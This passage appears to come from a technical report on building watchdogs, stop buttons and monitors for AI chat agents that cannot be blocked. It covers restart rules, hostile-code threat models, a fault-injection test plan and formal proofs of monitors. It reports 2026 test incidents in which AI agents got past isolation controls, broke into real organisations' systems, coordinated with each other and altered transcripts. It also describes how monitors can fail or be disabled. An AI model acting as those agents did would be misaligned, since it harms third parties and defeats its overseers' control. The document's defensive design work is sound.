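The EU AI Act also uses the idea of a safe state. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Each provider has to work out what that state is for its own system.

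These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A general chat service with web search would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants would.

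Article 14 concerns human oversight, so an automatic watchdog would not satisfy it on its own. The button should send its request to the gateway and the supervisor, not to the evaluation loop, which may have hung.

### Who may restart a stopped session

Only something outside the agent's machine may lift a stop, so an approval sent through the model or a plugin does not count. The reason for the stop determines who may restart the session.

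| Reason for the stop | Who may restart | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The loop hung or crashed | The supervisor, automatically, up to a fixed number of times | The supervisor starts a new process and checks the outside log for actions that already took effect |
| The monitor failed | The gateway, automatically | The monitor blocks a known bad example and passes a known good one |
| The monitor objected to the text | A human reviewer | The reviewer reads the passage and finds that the stop was wrong |
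| The agent broke a rule on actions, or someone may have tampered with it | Two operators together | They preserve the evidence, replace the credentials and rebuild the agent's machine from a clean copy |

Automatic restarts need a limit because the same conversation may hang the loop every time. Two attempts are enough for most temporary faults. Without the outside log, a restarted loop might repeat a step. For example, if the plugin ordered a book just before the hang, a second attempt could order another.

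When the monitor stops a conversation over its content, the user can always start a new one but should not be able to reopen the old one, because the user may have written the prompt that caused the violation. A reviewer who finds that the stop was a mistake can release the answer and report the error to whoever maintains the monitor. When the monitor stops an agent for suspected tampering, requiring a second operator to approve a restart makes it harder for one person to restart a compromised agent by mistake, under pressure or on purpose.

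Operators should restart a whole service in stages. Before Cloudflare turned its firewall back on in 2019, it tested its diagnosis and its fix in one city, on part of the traffic that excluded paying customers. A chat service should likewise admit a small share of its users at first, because if a million browsers reconnect at once, the overload delays the heartbeats and the watchdogs stop the service again.

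Operators will sometimes want to run the service without its monitor, as Cloudflare did for those 45 minutes. This should require the same two-person rule as a restart after tampering. The permission should expire after perhaps 15 minutes unless someone renews it, so that the service returns to failing closed by default.

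## Whether to treat the watched code as hostile, and how to test the watchdog

Requiring two operators to restart an agent after suspected tampering makes sense only if the agent might tamper, and designers disagree about whether to assume that it might. Some design for bugs rather than hostile code. The threat model for Yang's interceptor excludes attackers who control the runtime, and Siddique promotes a monitor that needs no extra process or server. They argue against stronger defenses because of the overhead. If the chat service runs 200 conversations on one machine and gives each a virtual machine that needs 256 MB for its own kernel and system programs, isolation alone takes about 50 GB of memory.

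Others, from Anderson in 1972 to NVIDIA today, design monitors to withstand code that may work against them. In the chat service, that code could be a compromised plugin or a model that exceeds its limits while pursuing its task. The model could disable the monitor without intending to. For example, an agent that runs short of memory halfway through a job may end the largest process it can find, which could be the monitor.

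### What the assumption changes

Bugs occur more or less at random, but hostile code can repeat an attack until it works. Suppose a certain combination of events lets one hang in 10,000 get past the watchdog. If the service hangs ten times a day, this happens about once in three years, which many builders would accept. A hostile plugin that can make 100 attempts a second would get past the watchdog in 100 seconds on average.

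| Design choice | Enough against bugs | Needed against hostile code |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of progress | A heartbeat from the code that finishes the work | Only what the gateway and supervisor count themselves |
| The monitor's process | Any separate process with reserved resources | A separate user account that the agent cannot control |
| Kernel | Shared with the agent | Preferably a separate one, in a virtual machine |
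| Speed of the text | Whatever the model produces | A limit that the gateway enforces |
| Outgoing connections | Open, with a log | Closed except for listed addresses |
| Restart after a stop | Automatic, a few times | By people, on a clean machine |

Whether or not the watched code is treated as hostile, the gateway holds the user's connection, the timer runs outside the agent's process, and the watchdog puts a time limit on every wait. An endless loop blocks a monitor in the same thread even if nobody wrote the loop maliciously. Treating the code as hostile therefore adds much more to the cost of containing the agent than to the cost of stopping it. A builder with little money can add the virtual machines later but should include the gateway from the start.

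NVIDIA defines four profiles with increasingly strict controls. The lowest is for coding with disposable data. It requires a restricted network and a recording of the session, and prohibits production credentials. The highest is for testing models without their usual safeguards. It requires communications to be blocked by default, automatic quarantine and the strongest isolation. In all four, the controls stay outside the agent's process.

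The chat service runs third-party plugins and reads web pages that strangers wrote, so its builder should treat the watched code as hostile. A company that runs its own code on its own weather records can reasonably design its watchdog just to catch bugs.

### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Much of the recent evidence for hostile behaviour comes from tests of how well AI agents can hack. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were trying to pass the test, and some of its tasks may have had no solution.

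Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the case on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, and their data are missing a small part of the activity.

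OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open, although they had been instructed that they had no internet access. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

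The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI says the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

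These cases support placing controls outside the agent, but they also show that builders can easily draw the boundary in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared internal service that they had permission to use. Any service an agent can contact is part of its boundary and needs its own controls. By 4 July, heavy agent activity had also made that service unavailable, apparently as a side effect. A watchdog that depended on the service would have stopped too, even if no agent had tried to stop it.

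An alarm alone was not enough either. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that nobody had to stop the run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. At 50 tokens a second, the chat service would generate 90,000 tokens in that time, so a user-facing stream needs an automatic stop. OpenAI also says its eventual goal for severe cases is fully autonomous shutdown.

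The delays were much longer when measured from the violation. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July. Anthropic did not find its earliest cases, which dated from April, until late July.

A watchdog should also keep its log in a copy that the agents it watches cannot reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. These findings can both be true if OpenAI's logs came from such a copy. OpenAI now advises using several independent controls for each security objective because it assumes that models may attack the controls themselves.

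These tests don't show how often runs go wrong in ordinary deployments. All three organisations ran them with reduced safeguards, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model AISI named is on sale in the configuration it tested. About 8% of runs went wrong at AISI and one in 23,500 at Anthropic, an almost 2,000-fold difference that mostly reflects different tasks and conditions.

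After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test, and found that ChatGPT's production harness and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its deployed safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies were judging their own products. If the original rate were 1%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 cases in a million sessions.

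The OpenAI case also cannot show whether agents would have blocked a working monitor, because OpenAI's system for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is weak evidence because OpenAI used what it learned from the same incident to improve the monitor.

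### A test plan for "cannot be blocked"

NVIDIA advises builders to state which paths a security claim covers, what it assumes and what it leaves out. "Cannot be blocked" is too vague to test. A testable version for the chat service is that, for each listed fault, no unapproved text reaches the user later than B seconds after the fault starts, and the stream closes and the agent's processes end within limits of their own. Each run has four steps:

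1. A test client plays the user, asks a question and records when each token arrives.
2. A test plugin sends a numbered message every 10 milliseconds to a small server on the client's machine, so that the tester can see when the plugin stops acting.
3. At a random moment, the client triggers the fault and notes the time.
4. The client records the last text, the closing of the stream and the last message from the plugin.

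All the times come from one clock, so the tester does not have to synchronise machines. The fault begins slightly after the client triggers it, so the measured latency is a little too long, which is safer than too short. The tester must record separate end points for the text, the stream and the plugin, because they can stop at different times.

| Fault | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
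| Endless loop | Runs one in ordinary Python, then one in compiled code that holds the interpreter lock | The supervisor ends the processes at the deadline, and the gateway closes the stream if the loop does not resume |
| Held lock | Locks the conversation record and never releases it | The monitor stops waiting at its time limit and ends the session without the record |
| Exhausted memory | Requests memory until the kernel refuses or kills the process | Only the agent's group loses processes, and the watchdog responds as fast as before |
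| Too many processes | Starts copies of a program without end | The kernel refuses new copies at the limit, and no process survives the stop |
| Full disk or log | Fills the disk, then produces events faster than the log can accept them | The stop does not wait for the disk, and the service stops when the log queue is full |
| Paused process | Suspends the loop, monitor, supervisor and gateway, one at a time | Another component notices each pause and acts within its limit |
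| Clock jump | Moves each machine's clock an hour forward, then an hour back | No deadline or lease changes |
| Lost network link | Silently discards all traffic on one link at a time | The gateway closes the stream, and the supervisor ends an agent that it can no longer coordinate with the gateway |

If the tester suspends the monitor for a minute, the monitor may resume and send a verdict from before the pause, and the gateway must not reopen the stream in response. If the tester pauses the gateway, the gateway's own watchdog timer should restart the machine.

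Clock jumps are dangerous if a program measures a lease by the time of day. If an administrator or a time server sets the gateway's clock back an hour, a one-second lease lasts an hour longer, which is enough for 180,000 tokens. Programs should use a monotonic clock, which only counts forward and which nobody can set. On Linux, the usual monotonic clock stops while the machine is suspended, so the tester should also suspend and wake the whole machine.

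The network test has to discard traffic rather than close the connection normally, because a normal close would notify the other end, and a watchdog that depends on that notice would wrongly pass. When the tester cuts the user's own link, the client cannot receive a closing message, so the tester has to check the gateway's log to confirm that the gateway stopped forwarding. The plugin's messages may also stop only because their link is down, so the tester has to check the agent's machine directly to learn whether the plugin has ended.

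For each fault, the tester should report the median and 99th percentile of the stop latency, along with the text released after the fault. The median shows the usual case, and the 99th percentile can reveal occasional delays, such as waiting for a busy disk.

The tester can calculate how quickly the gateway should stop. Suppose the monitor renews a one-second lease every 250 milliseconds and each renewal takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. If the monitor hangs at a random moment, it sent its last renewal up to 250 milliseconds earlier, so the gateway should stop forwarding between 800 and 1,050 milliseconds after the fault. The median should be 925 milliseconds, or about 46 tokens, and the 99th percentile about 1,048 milliseconds, or 52 tokens. A much higher 99th percentile would mean that something in the stop path waits for a resource the builder forgot. If the monitor approves text by sequence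 number, some approved text may still arrive after the fault, but no unapproved tokens should arrive in any run.

The tester needs 299 runs of each fault to be 95% confident that the slowest run is at or above the true 99th percentile, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Any run above B disproves the bound. If the watchdog stops the service in all 299 runs, that supports only the claim that it fails in less than about 1% of such faults.

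Faults also occur together, as when a runaway plugin fills the disk while the supervisor is trying to stop it. The eight faults form 28 pairs. Testing every pair takes about 70 hours on one machine, at 299 runs per pair and 30 seconds per run.

A watchdog that closed every stream immediately would pass all these tests. The tester should therefore also run healthy sessions, including ones with slow searches, weak phone connections or overloaded servers, and count how many the watchdog wrongly stops.

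To test the watchdog against hostile code, the tester repeats the faults with a plugin that keeps sending heartbeats while trying to interfere with the stop. The tester should run all these tests on the configuration that serves users, because the 2026 test environments lacked controls that the companies' products had, and should repeat them after every significant change. OpenAI warns that several small, seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap, and Anthropic lists checking every internet path before a test among the steps that might have prevented its incidents.

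### What existing tests and proofs cover

Fault injection, or causing faults on purpose, can show that a watchdog is much weaker than its designers believed. In the Toyota tests, the hardware watchdog triggered one restart in 24 cases, a detection rate of about 4%. That figure applies to one task dying at a time, and it does not predict how a different watchdog would perform.

Most recent work on agent monitors does not test whether a monitor keeps running when its host program hangs. The results for AgentTrust, NEXUS and ProbGuard cover the accuracy of verdicts, the time a check takes and the share of tasks an agent completes. None of these results comes from a run in which the host had hung, so a high detection score is no evidence that a monitor will run when that happens. Yang's tests of error handling come closest, but they still need a program that is running well enough to handle the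 error. NVIDIA claims that Sentry stops an agent in milliseconds but does not report a test with a hung host.

Proof can cover cases that no tester thought of, but only within its assumptions. In *TALISMAN*, Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues examine whether untrusted data can tamper with the reference monitors in Linux. When a program asks to open a file, a hook function in the monitor turns the request into a query that names the subject (who is asking), the object and the operation. A second function compares the query with the access rules. The hook must use data from the requesting program, so a hostile program might influence the query.

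Under strict noninterference, the usual standard, changing only untrusted data must never change the trusted parts of any query. This rejects sound code, such as a hook that returns an error at once for an invalid request and makes no query. Capobianco and colleagues therefore define a relaxed version. It compares two runs that differ only in untrusted data and make the lists of queries τ and τ′:

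- If τ is empty and τ′ is not, the run that produced τ must not return "success".
- If the same query call appears in both lists, its trusted arguments must be equal.

Their program analysed 145 hooks in three Linux monitors and verified 281 (80%) of the 351 arguments in their queries. Of those 281, 211 needed endorsement, meaning that the monitor's developers accept an untrusted value after it passes a suitable check, such as a comparison with a value the monitor recorded earlier. In SELinux, 63 of 102 hooks passed completely. In the other two monitors, AppArmor and Tomoyo, none of the 43 hooks did, because both monitors identify files by name. Some file systems treat "config" and "CONFIG" as the same file, so a rule that denies access to one spelling may not cover the other. A Linux maintainer confirmed the problem.

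The team analysed a Linux version from 2015 because its tools did not support newer ones. By a later version, 27 of the 145 hooks had changed substantially. The analysis also assumes that the monitor's own code is trustworthy and that memory errors elsewhere in the kernel cannot alter it. It treats a hook as a program that ends and returns a decision, so the proof does not cover hooks that never return.

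*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a language-model agent and its monitor. The definitions and proofs fill about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. In this model, a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything a stranger may have written, and the monitor allows or denies every tool call. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever hidden instructions let an attacker tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart.

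The main theorem shows that if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool a hidden instruction could call, and does so at the first untrusted read, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single call and that the model follows it on a schedule fixed in advance. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, a hidden instruction could call them in the meantime. For example, if the chat service could also send email, its monitor would have to remove that ability no later than the first web page, without waiting for suspicious behaviour. A task that required a reply by email after the search would then fail. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies everything is also relatively secure, so builders have to check separately that tasks still succeed.

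The theorem makes seven assumptions about the deployed system, including that a trusted program runs the plan, that the model can reach tools only through the monitor, and that a denied request has no effect the attacker can see. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that an attacker runs. The theorem does not cover the chat service, because its model decides when and what to search.

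Dongol defines a monitor by a starting state and two functions. One function updates the state as the agent acts. The other makes the decisions:

decide(state, tool, arguments) = (allowed or denied, new state)

In the definition, the agent makes its request and receives the answer in a single step, so the definition cannot describe a monitor that takes ten seconds or never answers. A proof about a watchdog would need a definition that includes a step in which time passes without an answer, and a rule for what the gateway does next.
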